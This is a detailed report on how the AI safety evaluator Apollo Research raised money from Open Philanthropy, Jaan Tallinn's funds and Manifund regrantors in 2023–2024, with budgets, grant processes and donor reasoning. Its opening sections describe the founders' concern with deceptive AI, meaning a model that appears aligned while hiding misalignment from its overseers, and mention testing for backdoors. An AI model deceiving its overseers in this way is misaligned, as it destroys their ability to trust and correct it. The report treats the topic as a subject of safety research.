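# How Apollo Research raised money in public, 2023–2024

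## What is Apollo Research, and who could fund it in 2023?

Apollo Research is an organisation in London that tests AI models for deception. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher from Nuremberg, launched it with seven colleagues on 29 May 2023. It relied mainly on donations in its first years and became a company in 2026. Between the launch and December 2024, its leaders publicly asked for money several times, and some of the donors replied publicly. These exchanges show how one third-party evaluator, an independent organisation that tests AI developers' models, raised the money to start.

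Apollo Research's launch post lists eight people: Hobbhahn as director, Lee Sharkey as head of research and strategy, Chris Akin as chief operating officer, and five researchers and engineers, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge. Scheurer was due to join some months later and Millidge soon left, so the working team was at first a little smaller. When the magazine Prospect profiled Hobbhahn in late 2023, the group had desks in a shared office in Whitechapel. The name refers to the Greek god associated with truth and light, not to the Moon missions.

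The founders worried about deception, by which they meant a model that looks aligned, is not, and hides this from the people overseeing it. A model is aligned, in the field's usual sense, if it pursues the goals its developers intend. They thought many routes to an AI catastrophe involve this kind of deception. They also thought a good detector would let alignment researchers check whether their methods had worked, give lawmakers concrete failures to look at, and let a developer learn that a model was deceptive before releasing it. Their strongest argument for detection was that it gives people several attempts at alignment where they might otherwise get only one, though they did not expect it to make AI safe by itself.

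Apollo built behavioural evaluations, or evals, and did interpretability research. Evals are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testing directly for deception is hard and possibly risky, so the team planned to test for its components, such as whether a model has goals, reasons about how to achieve them, and knows what situation it is in. The founders compared this to establishing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. The team was working on superposition, in which a neural network stores many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons, making any single neuron hard to interpret. It also wanted to grade interpretability tools on tasks with known answers, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a network.

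Apollo needed both arms, behavioural evaluation and interpretability, because the founders expected that capable enough models would fool every behavioural test, and auditors would then have to examine the models' internals. The founders said interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models, so the two arms would run separately and merge later. They also used this combination to distinguish Apollo from ARC Evals (now METR), an older evaluation group. ARC Evals relied mostly on behavioural tests for a wide range of dangerous abilities, including self-replication, while Apollo planned to cover fewer abilities in more depth.

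Apollo Research intended this work to lead to audits. Its website described its intended role as a "third-party external auditor" for the companies building the most advanced models (Apollo Research, 2023).

### Why the work needed donors

Apollo Research couldn't earn money from audits in 2023 because it first had to invent the tests. Its founders said they had enough ideas, but progress depended on how many people were running experiments. Those people needed salaries long before anyone knew whether the experiments would work. Apollo named salaries and computing as its two largest costs when it answered a question on the funding site Manifund that summer.

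Apollo also couldn't count on having models to audit, because the most advanced ones belonged to a few companies and no law required them to give outside testers access. In its launch post, Apollo treated access as something it had yet to secure, and said its research could be useful to academics and the companies' own staff even if it never audited a leading model. That was a reasonable argument to make to a donor, but it would not have persuaded many investors.

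The founders considered selling audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and interpretability tools, but said they were wary of the incentives that would follow. This is an old problem in auditing, since an auditor who depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to be lenient. The founders said they preferred philanthropic or public money to cover everything, though they kept open the option of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests.

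Investors remained a possibility. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a personal essay from September 2023, Hobbhahn wrote that venture capitalists far outnumber donors and that some of them care about AI safety for the right reasons. However, a venture-backed group must eventually make a product. Hobbhahn expected government grants to become available but thought the schemes opaque and the odds of success lower than with the established donors. Those donors were putting high double-digit millions of dollars a year into AI safety, by Hobbhahn's rough estimate. The essay named two of them, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which became funders of Apollo.

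### Gap, room and runway

Appeals of this kind use three measures that are easy to confuse: runway, funding gap and room for more funding. Suppose a laboratory has $600,000 in the bank and spends $100,000 a month. Its runway, the time it can keep operating on the money it has, is six months. If its plan for the coming year, including a few new hires, costs $1.5 million, its funding gap is the $900,000 it has not yet secured. If its director believes it could make good use of a further $3 million with still more people and computers, that $3 million is its room for more funding.

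The funding gap is specific to a plan and changes when the plan does. Room for more funding is a judgement about how much the organisation could absorb, so donors have more reason to dispute it. Runway depends on what the laboratory does next. If it hires at once and its costs rise to $125,000 a month, the same $600,000 lasts less than five months. A group can therefore have enough money to operate for most of a year and still truthfully say that a lack of funding is holding it back. Apollo was in roughly that position in 2023. In its launch post, it put its first-year gap at $1.4 million and its room for more funding at several times that amount.

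### A charity to hold the money

Apollo was a new group in London with no charitable status of its own, which made it awkward to give to. It therefore used a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers donations on a project's behalf. The sponsor was Rethink Priorities, an American research charity that also handled administration for other organizations. Donors gave to Rethink Priorities and sent an email earmarking the gift for Apollo, which received the full amount, according to Apollo's donation page. These gifts were tax-deductible in the United States, and partner charities offered similar arrangements in Britain, Germany and Canada.

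Sponsorship also covered a good deal of administration. In a period that began in July 2022 and included 2023, Rethink Priorities' projects team completed seven hiring rounds, onboarded 71 people and handled 20 visa applications for its sponsored projects, according to *Rethink Priorities*, Impala's profile of the charity. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support* describes the service as fee-based. Apollo's promise that it would receive all of a gift therefore presumably meant that the gift was earmarked for Apollo, and that the fee came from elsewhere in its budget. In a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page, Akin credited the arrangement with letting Apollo launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". The founders had meant to leave the sponsorship after six to twelve months, but Apollo was still among the sponsored projects in 2024.

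### Three routes to a grant

**Open Philanthropy**, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest of Apollo's publicly recorded philanthropic funders in these years. It rarely asked for a formal proposal. By its own account, a grant usually began with an hour's conversation between a staff member and the potential grantee. An investigator then examined the plan, the budget and the likely difficulties, typically over one to three months. If the case seemed strong, the investigator wrote it up for senior leadership, who gave or refused "conditional approval", often within two weeks. Open Philanthropy then recommended the grant to a funding partner, such as the Good Ventures foundation, which made its own legal checks and paid. Of more than 3,500 grants that had reached this last stage, over 99.5 per cent went through. Afterwards the investigator checked in about every six months, and a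 renewal required a new investigation.

The whole sequence commonly took several months. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* page dates the award to June 2023, within about a month of the launch, so unless the investigation was unusually quick, Apollo's largest early grant was under discussion before Apollo launched publicly. The sponsor may also have shortened the wait. In 2023 the median time from the start of the final stage to payment was 25 days for American non-profits and 47 for international grantees.

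**The Survival and Flourishing Fund** gives away money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. It uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Several recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount, which is called a marginal value function. The funders state how far they wish to defer to each recommender. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving money to whatever they value most at that point, counting what the others have already given. The recommenders discuss the result, revise their estimates and run the algorithm again. In the 2023 round described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the funders could then make final adjustments.

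In a simplified funding round, Ana and Ben each direct $200,000, in slices of $100,000, to two applicants, a laboratory and an institute. The numbers are the good that Ana and Ben each expect from each successive slice.

| Slice received by the applicant | Ana: laboratory | Ana: institute | Ben: laboratory | Ben: institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
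| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ana goes first and gives to the laboratory, whose first slice is worth 10 to her, against 4 for the institute's. Ben also likes the laboratory best, but Ana has already funded its first slice. A second slice there is worth 5 to him and a first slice for the institute is worth 6, so he gives to the institute. Ana then gives to the laboratory again (8 against 2), and Ben to the institute (4 against 2). Each applicant ends with $200,000. Had they decided separately, Ana would have given the laboratory $200,000 and Ben would have given it another $100,000, funding a third slice that neither of them values much.

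Now suppose that during the discussion Ana becomes less keen on the laboratory and cuts her value for its second and third slices to 1. On her second turn, she gives to the institute instead. Ben values a second slice for the laboratory at 5 and a third for the institute at only 1, so he then funds the laboratory, which still gets its $200,000. The Fund designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so an award is weak evidence that the group was convinced.

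A full round takes months, so the Fund also offers speculation grants for applicants who cannot wait. It began them in 2022 with about 20 volunteers, who had about $4 million between them, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Each volunteer can approve grants quickly and alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Tallinn invited to be one of them, had $200,000 to direct. The round later subtracts the early grant from the total it recommends and pays the applicant the difference. An applicant with an early grant of $50,000 and a recommendation of $80,000 receives another $30,000. If the recommendation is smaller than the early grant, the applicant keeps the early grant and receives nothing more. Adding an organisation's speculation grant to its full award from the same round is therefore likely to count some money twice.

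The volunteers have a reason to choose well, because later recommenders grade their grants and their budgets are replenished based on those grades. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of a volunteer with $200,000 who spends $50,000 on a grant. Recommenders in the next round rate the grant highly, so the volunteer gets $99,000 of budget back and can now direct $249,000.

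In the summer of 2023, Lightspeed Grants offered a third way to apply for the same money. This new scheme, run by the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, had a short application and offered an answer in about two months. It had its own recommenders, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and the Fund took them into account so that nobody who had applied to both would accidentally get too much. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk charity, also put money into the Fund's round, but none of it went to Apollo. Applying through all three routes was worthwhile because different people judged each application, though most of the money in each route came from Tallinn.

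**Manifund** was the smallest of the three routes and the most open. It opened its regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. Under Manifund's model, a donor divides a sum among individuals called regrantors, who each decide alone where to spend their share. The first 14 regrantors had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. A regrantor could approach a project, or a project could post an application on the site and wait for offers, much as on Kickstarter. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legal and fit the charity's mission, and released the money. They hoped the process would take under two weeks.

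Manifund considered itself best suited to requests of $1,000 to $200,000, and Apollo asked for about three times the top of that range. Manifund published nearly everything, including the application, the size of each grant and the regrantor's reasons. Open Philanthropy's page on its first Apollo grant is only a few sentences long, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement lists Apollo in one row of a long table. Most of what is publicly known about why people did or did not want to fund Apollo comes from the Manifund comments.

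### Where Apollo asked

Apollo made its appeals in four documents. The first is the launch post, which Apollo published on its own website on 29 May 2023 and, in a longer version, the next day on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers and their donors read. The versions differ in what they say about money, and the founders revised the forum text again on 4 June after changing their hiring plans. The second document is that summer's Manifund application, with the founders' replies to questions underneath. The third and fourth are progress reports, one after Apollo's first year and one after eighteen months, in December 2024. Apollo gave both to its Manifund donors as an account of its work. It shared the later report when it closed the Manifund listing after, as it admitted, "forgetting about it for a long time".

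Only the Manifund application was written mainly to raise money. The other three are longer texts about research that include a request for funding, and Apollo seems never to have published a general fundraising post. Hobbhahn's September essay comes closest. In it, he urges funders to offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. But he wrote it in a personal capacity, and the money was for organisations that did not yet exist.

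## How much did Apollo ask for, and what was it to buy?

Between late May and the summer of 2023, Apollo gave donors six different funding figures, from about $600,000 to $20 million. Some were the amount Apollo lacked and others were the amount it thought it could use, so they conflict less than they seem to.

| Sum | Where Apollo gave it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 million | Forum launch post, 30 May | Money still missing for the first year |
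| $4–6 million | Launch post, on the forums and Apollo's own site | The most it could use well on top of existing funds, with no period stated |
| $7–10 million | Forum launch post, revised 4 June | The same, after a change in hiring plans |
| About $600,000 | Manifund application | Three more technical staff for a year |
| $5–7 million | Comments under the application | What it could spend productively in its first year |
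| $10–20 million | Comments under the application | The same for its second year |

### The launch figures

Only the $1.4 million was strictly a funding gap. Apollo Research published no budget with it, so donors could not see the year's total cost or how many people the plan included. Apollo later used a planning figure of $200,000 per person per year, and at that rate its seven working staff would have cost $1.4 million. But Apollo already had some starter funding, so a gap of that size suggests that the plan went beyond keeping the founding team employed, perhaps to a few hires, better pay or a reserve. The founders said that they paid less than competitive salaries and meant to raise them as the group grew. They said they would start hiring once the gap closed, but could not say when that would be or how many people they could take on.

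Five days after the forum post went up, the founders struck out the larger figure, $4–6 million, and replaced it with $7–10 million. They explained only, in a footnote, that they had been "re-adjusting our hiring trajectory". They left the $1.4 million unchanged. Apparently they had changed their minds about how far they could grow with plenty of money, but not about the basic plan for the year. The midpoint of the larger estimate had risen by 70 per cent in under a week, so a donor had good reason to treat that estimate as a rough guess. Apollo Research kept the original $4–6 million on its website and mentioned a funding gap there without giving its size.

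The founders also wrote in the forum post that they should take a few months to consolidate before growing further. They could still need money urgently, because hiring takes time. They later explained on Manifund that most hiring rounds take three months from the job advertisement to the new person's arrival. A group that wants new staff in the autumn therefore needs to know in early summer that it can pay them.

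### Three researchers for $600,000

The Manifund application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, was much more specific. Apollo's founders wanted to hire one person for the evals team, one for interpretability and one who could work on either. Each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, computing and other overheads. The total for three would be $450,000 to $750,000, and Apollo asked for the midpoint, $600,000. It wanted the new staff to start by the end of September or early in the last quarter of the year. It already had some money for new hires, but said that no other funder had covered these three posts.

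About $200,000 paid for a year of one researcher's work, a figure donors could compare with what other groups charged. Apollo cost more than independent researchers, whose applications usually leave out pensions, insurance, office space and computing, but less than the larger laboratories. Apollo pointed out that many technical jobs at AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area started at more than $200,000 in salary alone, and that the AI developer Anthropic paid software engineers in London £250,000 to £420,000 before equity.

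Apollo said its salaries were between a tenth and a half of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. A tenth of Anthropic's London range would be £25,000 to £42,000, and Apollo was budgeting at least $150,000 per person, including overheads. It may have been counting equity, or comparing the most senior staff. It hoped to narrow the gap so that the big developers paid between 1.5 and five times as much as it did, which would let it keep its staff and attract new people.

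Apollo also compared its total funding with that of other new laboratories. Redwood Research, an AI safety group in California, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million after a year, and a second non-profit, which Apollo did not name, had started with $14.5 million. Both aimed to pay roughly what large technology companies pay. The comparison made Apollo's funding look modest, but Redwood was an awkward example. That September, Hobbhahn himself wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that Redwood had wanted to grow fairly quickly and had recently decided to shrink again. He still thought the money had been well spent, since Redwood had trained many good researchers.

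The application raised about half of what Apollo Research first asked for. Apollo's account on the site shows a first withdrawal of $310,249, which would pay one and a half researchers for a year at Apollo's planning rate.

### How much could it absorb?

Apollo gave the $5–7 million and $10–20 million figures when Manifund's Austin Chen asked whether it could productively spend so much money. They are estimates of how much more funding Apollo could use. Apollo forecast that, with the money, it would probably have 15 to 30 people by June 2024.

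At $200,000 per person, a team growing evenly from seven people to 15 over a year would cost about $2.2 million, and one growing to 30 would cost about $3.7 million. Both sums are well below $5–7 million, so the rest would have had to go on higher pay, more computing or faster hiring. Apollo did not break the figure down. The gap is wider for the second-year estimate of $10–20 million, which would cover 50 to 100 people for a year at the same rate, or 25 to 50 if the cost per person doubled. Apollo would have entered that year with 30 people at most.

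The first-year estimate is also hard to reconcile with the launch post, which said Apollo could use another $7–10 million. Apollo had raised a little over $2 million by the time it answered Chen. If $5–7 million was its total spending for the year, it could have used only about $3–5 million more. Either the launch figure extended into the second year, or the founders had already become more cautious. They never said what period the launch figure covered, so it is impossible to tell which.

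Apollo told Chen that it had enough money to operate for about a year with its current team. At its own planning rate, $2 million would have paid those seven people for nearly a year and a half, but Apollo had set some of the money aside for new hires. It could have grown to 15 people by June 2024 on roughly the money it already had, but it would then have had almost nothing left to pay them.

Apollo Research argued that having more than ten months of runway made planning much easier and helped with recruiting, because experienced people are less willing to join an organisation that might close within the year. Some of the benefit of raising $5–7 million would therefore come from holding money in reserve, as well as from spending it.

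### Hiring before the money was certain

In a hiring post of 4 August 2023, Apollo Research said that it aimed to make one to three offers for the interpretability team and two to four for the evals team, "depending on funding and fit", with start dates between September and November. At the planning rate, three hires would cost about $600,000 a year and seven about $1.4 million. Apollo had never announced that the launch gap was closed. It had also recently hired Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir full-time to work on policy and was adding a part-time colleague, though the Manifund request was only for technical staff.

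Good candidates seem to have been plentiful. Hobbhahn wrote in the September essay that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire, and that the applications to that one round could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places, but said he had no solid method for estimating this. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), published that November, he reported having run perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year and again described far more good applicants than positions. Both essays were personal, but Hobbhahn also headed an organisation that wanted money to hire, and nobody outside Apollo could check the applications.

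Hobbhahn said groups turned good candidates away for two reasons, a lack of funding and a lack of mentors. A donor can directly fix only the lack of funding. Apollo said it had enough managers, because several of its staff had supervised others before.

### No stated gap in 2024

A year after the launch, Apollo Research (2024) no longer published a funding gap. In its one-year report of 29 May, Apollo briefly stated that it had "more room for funding" and invited readers to get in touch, but it gave no amount and didn't list the posts that the money would fill. Apollo made the same general appeal in December, and in Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), the short web notice for its second report, it also said that it was actively hiring for several positions.

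The second report, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), is clearer about the kind of money Apollo wanted. The leaders said they were still looking for "recurring 7-figure long-term commitments" from philanthropic funders, which means at least $1 million from each, presumably every year. At the 2023 planning rate, $1 million pays for five people and a staff of 20 would cost about $4 million, so Apollo would have needed several such donors or one who gave much more. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 that followed the award of June 2023, but a single grant of that size did not meet the need because it would run out.

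Apollo said more about what it would do with the money than about how much it needed. It wanted to hire more people, pay "less uncompetitive salaries", and find a large funder for its interpretability work. Its leaders argued that most interpretability research follows directions that the leading AI companies are also pursuing, and that an organisation outside those companies should improve interpretability methods and look for faults in them. Apollo hoped to become that organisation.

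Apollo gave no reason for dropping the figures. By 2024 it had commercial contracts alongside its grants, which would have made it harder to state a single funding gap, and it may have preferred to discuss its budget with large donors in private. The change left small donors with less information, since in 2023 they could at least see that three posts were unfilled and what each would cost.

### What happened to the plans

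Apollo grew from seven to 15 full-time-equivalent staff in about eight months, according to Apollo Research's one-year report, reaching the bottom of the range it had forecast for June 2024. In the following six months it hired five more full-time staff, which would bring it to about 20 if nobody left. Its growth to 15 shows only that it could build a team of that size with the money it got. Because the forecast was conditional on funding, the result does not show that Apollo had overestimated how many people it could take on. Apollo reported that new staff were typically ready to contribute to its main projects within a week or two, which supports its estimate.

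The estimates of $5–7 million and $10–20 million remained largely untested. Apollo did not publish its total spending, but the accounts of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, give a rough ceiling. In 2023, Rethink Priorities supported 11 outside projects, including Apollo, which together spent $5.1 million. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the American tax filing for 2024, lists direct costs of $6.4 million for the ten projects it supported that year, which included Apollo and Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. These figures cover calendar years, while Apollo's second year ran from June 2024, and they may omit money that Apollo spent outside the sponsorship. Even so, Apollo very probably spent far less than the $10 million a year it had said it could use.

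The tax filing also allows a rough check on Apollo's range of $150,000 to $250,000 per hire. The ten projects had 39 staff in total at the end of 2024, which works out at about $164,000 each. That is towards the bottom of Apollo's range, but the average covers some very different organisations.

Apollo reported that its spending was within 2 per cent of budget in the two full quarters before May 2024, and within 3 per cent in each of the first three quarters of that year. This is evidence that its managers could predict their costs, but little evidence about whether a budget three times as large would have been useful. Apollo aimed to keep at least six months of runway. It averaged nine months in the second half of 2024, which was safe but less than the ten months or more it had told donors in 2023 that it wanted.

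The reserve needed for nine months of runway grows with the number of staff. At $200,000 per person a year, it is $2.25 million for a staff of 15 and $3 million for a staff of 20. Hiring five more people would therefore have added $1 million to Apollo's annual costs and required another $750,000 in reserve to maintain the same runway.

More staff would not have solved every problem, because some were errors of judgement about research, and a bigger team might have made those errors more expensive. In the Manifund application, Apollo had expected to show results from both its evals and its interpretability work by the end of September 2023. But it kept its interpretability work private for the first six months because it feared that publication might help developers build more capable models. It later concluded that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. It also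 reported that it had tried to apply a new interpretability method to large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones, with mostly negative results. Another project, which aimed to show from start to finish how training could make a model deceptive, proved far too ambitious, and Apollo cut it down drastically.

Apollo's departure from its fiscal sponsor was also delayed. In December 2024 Apollo's leaders expected it in the next quarter, but Apollo Research (2026) didn't announce the move until January 2026.

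### What the search for money cost

Fundraising took a significant part of the leaders' time in the first year, more than they had expected, and Apollo Research said that this took time away from the work itself. Because it was short of money, Apollo could not make offers to exceptional candidates quickly enough or with enough certainty, and could not match the salaries they expected, so some of them took jobs in industry. Apollo wrote that the shortage also made it harder to keep staff.

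Apollo could not promise a post until it knew it could pay for it, and a candidate with an offer from a technology company would not usually wait months for a grant decision. A comment by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy under Hobbhahn's September essay helps explain why funders were slow. She wrote that she was the only person there who worked primarily on grants for technical AI safety research, and that she could not assess all the plausible proposals. She had held off on an open call for applications because she could not have kept up with it. She also said that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for supporting the same person in other ways.

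Apollo's popularity may have made matters worse. Apollo told Manifund that several funders had assumed someone else had already covered its whole funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. If so, Apollo had to explain to each of them that it still needed money, which takes up a director's time.

By December 2024, Apollo Research said that it had dealt with most of the difficulties in its first report, but that fundraising had still "meaningfully detracted" from the time its leaders spent on research and management. It did not say how much time they had lost, or how many candidates. These claims come from reports that also asked for donations, so Apollo had an obvious reason to stress the harm done by a shortage of money. The claims are believable, partly because Apollo was open about its own mistakes in the same reports, but a donor could not use them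 to work out how much research another $1 million would have saved.

Recruitment appears to have become easier. All five people Apollo hired in the second half of 2024 were its first choices, and its applicants were more senior than before. Apollo was still asking for money to raise salaries, so low pay had not prevented these hires. They do not show how many other people Apollo wanted to make offers to, or who never applied because of the pay.

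## Who gave, how much, and with what reservations?

Apollo's known donors gave it about $5.2 million between June 2023 and the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy provided 72 per cent of that and Jaan Tallinn 22 per cent, through several channels. The remaining 6 per cent came through Manifund, whose donors were the only ones to explain their decisions publicly at any length.

### The public grants

The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for late 2023 and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the ledger on Apollo's Manifund account.

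| Source of the money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, startup costs | June 2023 | $1,535,480 |
| Lightspeed Grants | Second half of 2023 | $277,169 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2023 | $490,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing .Com | Second half of 2023 | $115,331 |
| Manifund donors | Summer 2023 to late 2024 | $329,409 |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | May 2024 | $2,178,700 |
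| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2024 | $251,000 |
| Total | | $5,177,089 |

Lightspeed, the Fund and its sister body Survival and Flourishing .Com announced their 2023 awards together, including $882,500 for Apollo. Some accounts give $643,000 for the same round, which leaves out the first Lightspeed instalment of $239,500. The Fund had paid its entire $490,000 as a speculation grant before the full round. Apollo reported this money on Manifund that summer as roughly $500,000 in speculation grants.

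Two regrantors on Manifund, Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger, gave $200,000 and $100,000 respectively. Gifts of $9,999 and $250 brought the first withdrawal to $310,249. Smaller donations raised the total to $329,409 by about November 2024, and another $10,000 arrived around the start of 2025.

The table is incomplete. Apollo Research wrote in its application that it could not publish a detailed list of its funders. Austin Chen of Manifund asked for at least the total, and Apollo then got permission from its two largest funders to disclose their amounts. It said its other donors had given less than $200,000 in total. By May 2024, Apollo counted seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. The table shows only five sources up to that date, even counting each of Tallinn's channels separately, so some donors are probably missing.

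Apollo depended heavily on one funder, as many AI safety groups did. Benjamin Todd, who had been a recommender in the Fund's 2024 round, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that groups eligible for money from Good Ventures, the foundation Open Philanthropy advises, often got 80 per cent of their funding from it. He called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". At Apollo's planning rate of $200,000 per person, the second Open Philanthropy grant would pay for 11 people for a year. Apollo had 15 staff when it received the grant, so it could hardly have replaced that money from its other known donors.

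### Did the $1.4 million gap close?

When Apollo Research announced a first-year funding gap of $1.4 million, it said it already had "sufficient starter funding to get us off the ground". It did not say how much, or from whom. Known grants from the launch to the end of 2023 totaled about $2.74 million, nearly twice the gap, but some of that money may have been part of the starter funding.

| Grants already counted as starter funding | New money by the end of 2023 | Result |
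|---|---|---|
| Neither large grant | $2.74 million | Closed, with $1.34 million to spare |
| Open Philanthropy's $1,535,480 | $1.21 million | About $0.2 million short |
| Open Philanthropy's grant and the Fund's $490,000 | $0.72 million | About half filled |

The first case seems unlikely. It would leave only the small donors to supply the starter funding, and $200,000 would have paid seven people for less than two months at the planning rate. Apollo also told Manifund that several funders had wrongly assumed its gap was already covered. By then it had raised more than $2 million, so if none of that had been part of the starter funding, the original gap would have been closed. Apollo may have enlarged its plans in the meantime, as it had done in June.

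Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore probably part of the starter funding, and the known grants left a gap of $0.2–0.7 million. If the unnamed donors gave after the launch, they could have covered nearly all of a $0.2 million gap. It is unclear whether the starter funding also included the Fund's $490,000, because the Fund's announcement does not date the speculation grant. Either way, new money closed at least half the gap within the year, though some of it came too late to help Apollo plan its autumn hiring.

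### Why the Manifund donors gave

Hume cited the founders' record and their research plans. Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey had published work that, in Hume's view, contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a way of separating the concepts that a neural network stores in overlapping sets of neurons. Hume also thought that evals and interpretability were unusually good subjects for an outside group, since a small team could make progress without much computing power. A laboratory in London could also hire people who would struggle to get an American visa.

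Hubinger supported Apollo mostly because of its research. He wrote that an ideal agenda for a new alignment organisation would be "pretty close to what Apollo has settled on", and he particularly liked the combination of deception evals with interpretability. He and Hume agreed to give a combined $300,000. Hume gave the larger share because he rated Apollo higher relative to the other grants he could make. No regrantor had started with more than $400,000, so Hume's share was a large commitment.

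Hubinger disclosed that Hobbhahn had been his mentee in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, and gave the mentorship as a reason for his confidence in Hobbhahn. He knew more about Hobbhahn's abilities than a stranger could have learned from an application, but he also had a personal reason to want a former student to succeed. Manifund accepts this trade-off because it asks individuals to use their own knowledge and contacts. Hume declared no such tie and gave twice as much, although he too had met both founders and was relying partly on his impression of them.

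Marcus Abramovitch, the third regrantor involved, was the most enthusiastic. He thought several team members could have worked at the top AI companies, and that Apollo might become a centre for AI safety in Europe. He also thought it might absorb more than $20 million a year within four years, which appealed to him because he believed donors in effective altruism had trouble finding groups that could spend large sums well. He wanted Apollo to remain a non-profit and not sell audits, and thought funding in the first few years would be pivotal for this.

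### Growth, cost and access

Hubinger's first reservation was that Apollo might grow too quickly. He wanted it to be well funded but was wary of the money going straight into hiring, which was bound to happen under this application because the $600,000 was for three new posts. Anton Makiievskyi, a former poker player who volunteered for Manifund and donated through it, had the same concern but said he could not judge it. He thought that if only money limited Apollo's output, the grant would be "amazing", at least as good as funding most independent researchers. Chen added that good people are hard to find and harder to manage, though he had learned this from technology start-ups and was less sure that it held for research laboratories.

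Apollo Research replied that in its case growing too slowly was the greater risk. It said that its experiments needed more people and that many of the team had already worked together. It also expected new evals organisations to appear that did not care about catastrophic risk, and wanted the leading groups to include some that did. It added that it could stop hiring after one round if things went badly, whereas hiring at short notice would be hard.

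Stopping is harder than that suggests, because a hiring freeze prevents new costs but doesn't reduce existing ones. If Apollo had grown to 15 people and then decided this was too many, it would still have been spending about $3 million a year at its planning rate until people left. The argument is stronger for a small first round, and three posts were a modest addition to a team of seven.

Abramovitch's main reservation was that Apollo seemed expensive per person compared with the other projects on Manifund. Apollo replied that independent researchers usually leave overheads out of their budgets. Abramovitch had largely answered the objection himself, since he would much rather see someone working at Apollo than alone, and he thought donors should rarely fund independent researchers until groups like Apollo were fully funded. His answer assumes that a researcher gets much more done inside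 a team. That is plausible for work that needs shared software and supervision, but neither he nor Apollo offered evidence of how large the difference was.

Hubinger also doubted that a small laboratory could get access to the most advanced models. He thought Apollo's work would go slowly without it, and he would be especially worried if Apollo drew in people who could otherwise do safety research inside a large AI company. Apollo did not answer this under the application. It had already said in its launch post that some of its research would be useful without such access. That addresses only part of his objection, since the same researchers might still have done more at a company.

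Apollo got better access than Hubinger had feared. By May 2024, it had done pre-release red-teaming of OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, which lets customers train a model further. By December, it had tested OpenAI's o1 model before public deployment and was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody can know what Apollo's staff would have achieved at one of those companies instead.

### Why didn't the large funders pay for everything?

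Abramovitch could not understand why Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not fund Apollo in full. He guessed that they feared starting another "AI accelerator", a safety group that ends up speeding the technology along, or that they wanted to save their money and let others contribute. Apollo responded to the first concern by saying that it trained no models, so becoming an AI developer would take a lot of effort, and that it had a policy of restricting who saw research that might help developers build more capable systems.

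A shortage of staff at Open Philanthropy is at least as good an explanation. Ajeya Cotra said that same summer that she was the only person there working mainly on technical safety grants. Todd later wrote that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical safety groups, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. Neither was writing about Apollo in particular, and Open Philanthropy has not said publicly why it chose $1.5 million.

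Abramovitch was also troubled that donors had no good way to agree on how much Apollo should receive. Apollo naturally wanted to raise as much as it could, which he thought was not best for the field as a whole and took up a lot of Apollo's time. He thought there should probably be a cap on its first-year funding, but did not know what it should be. Apollo replied that its spending target was "not infinite" and that it had obvious uses for more money now. This was a reasonable case for funding three more researchers, but it did not give donors an upper limit.

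### Waiting for someone else to pay

Chen supported the grant but played devil's advocate. He expected other funders, particularly Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to fund Apollo too, and suggested that Manifund's regrantors might do more good by being the first to fund small, new projects. Apollo mostly agreed and hoped that larger institutions or sympathetic investors would soon fund it fully. But nobody had yet funded the three posts. If several funders reason as Chen did, a popular group can stay short of money.

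*Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), a post by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that if two donors would each willingly fill a charity's whole funding gap, each does better by letting the other fill it and giving elsewhere. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

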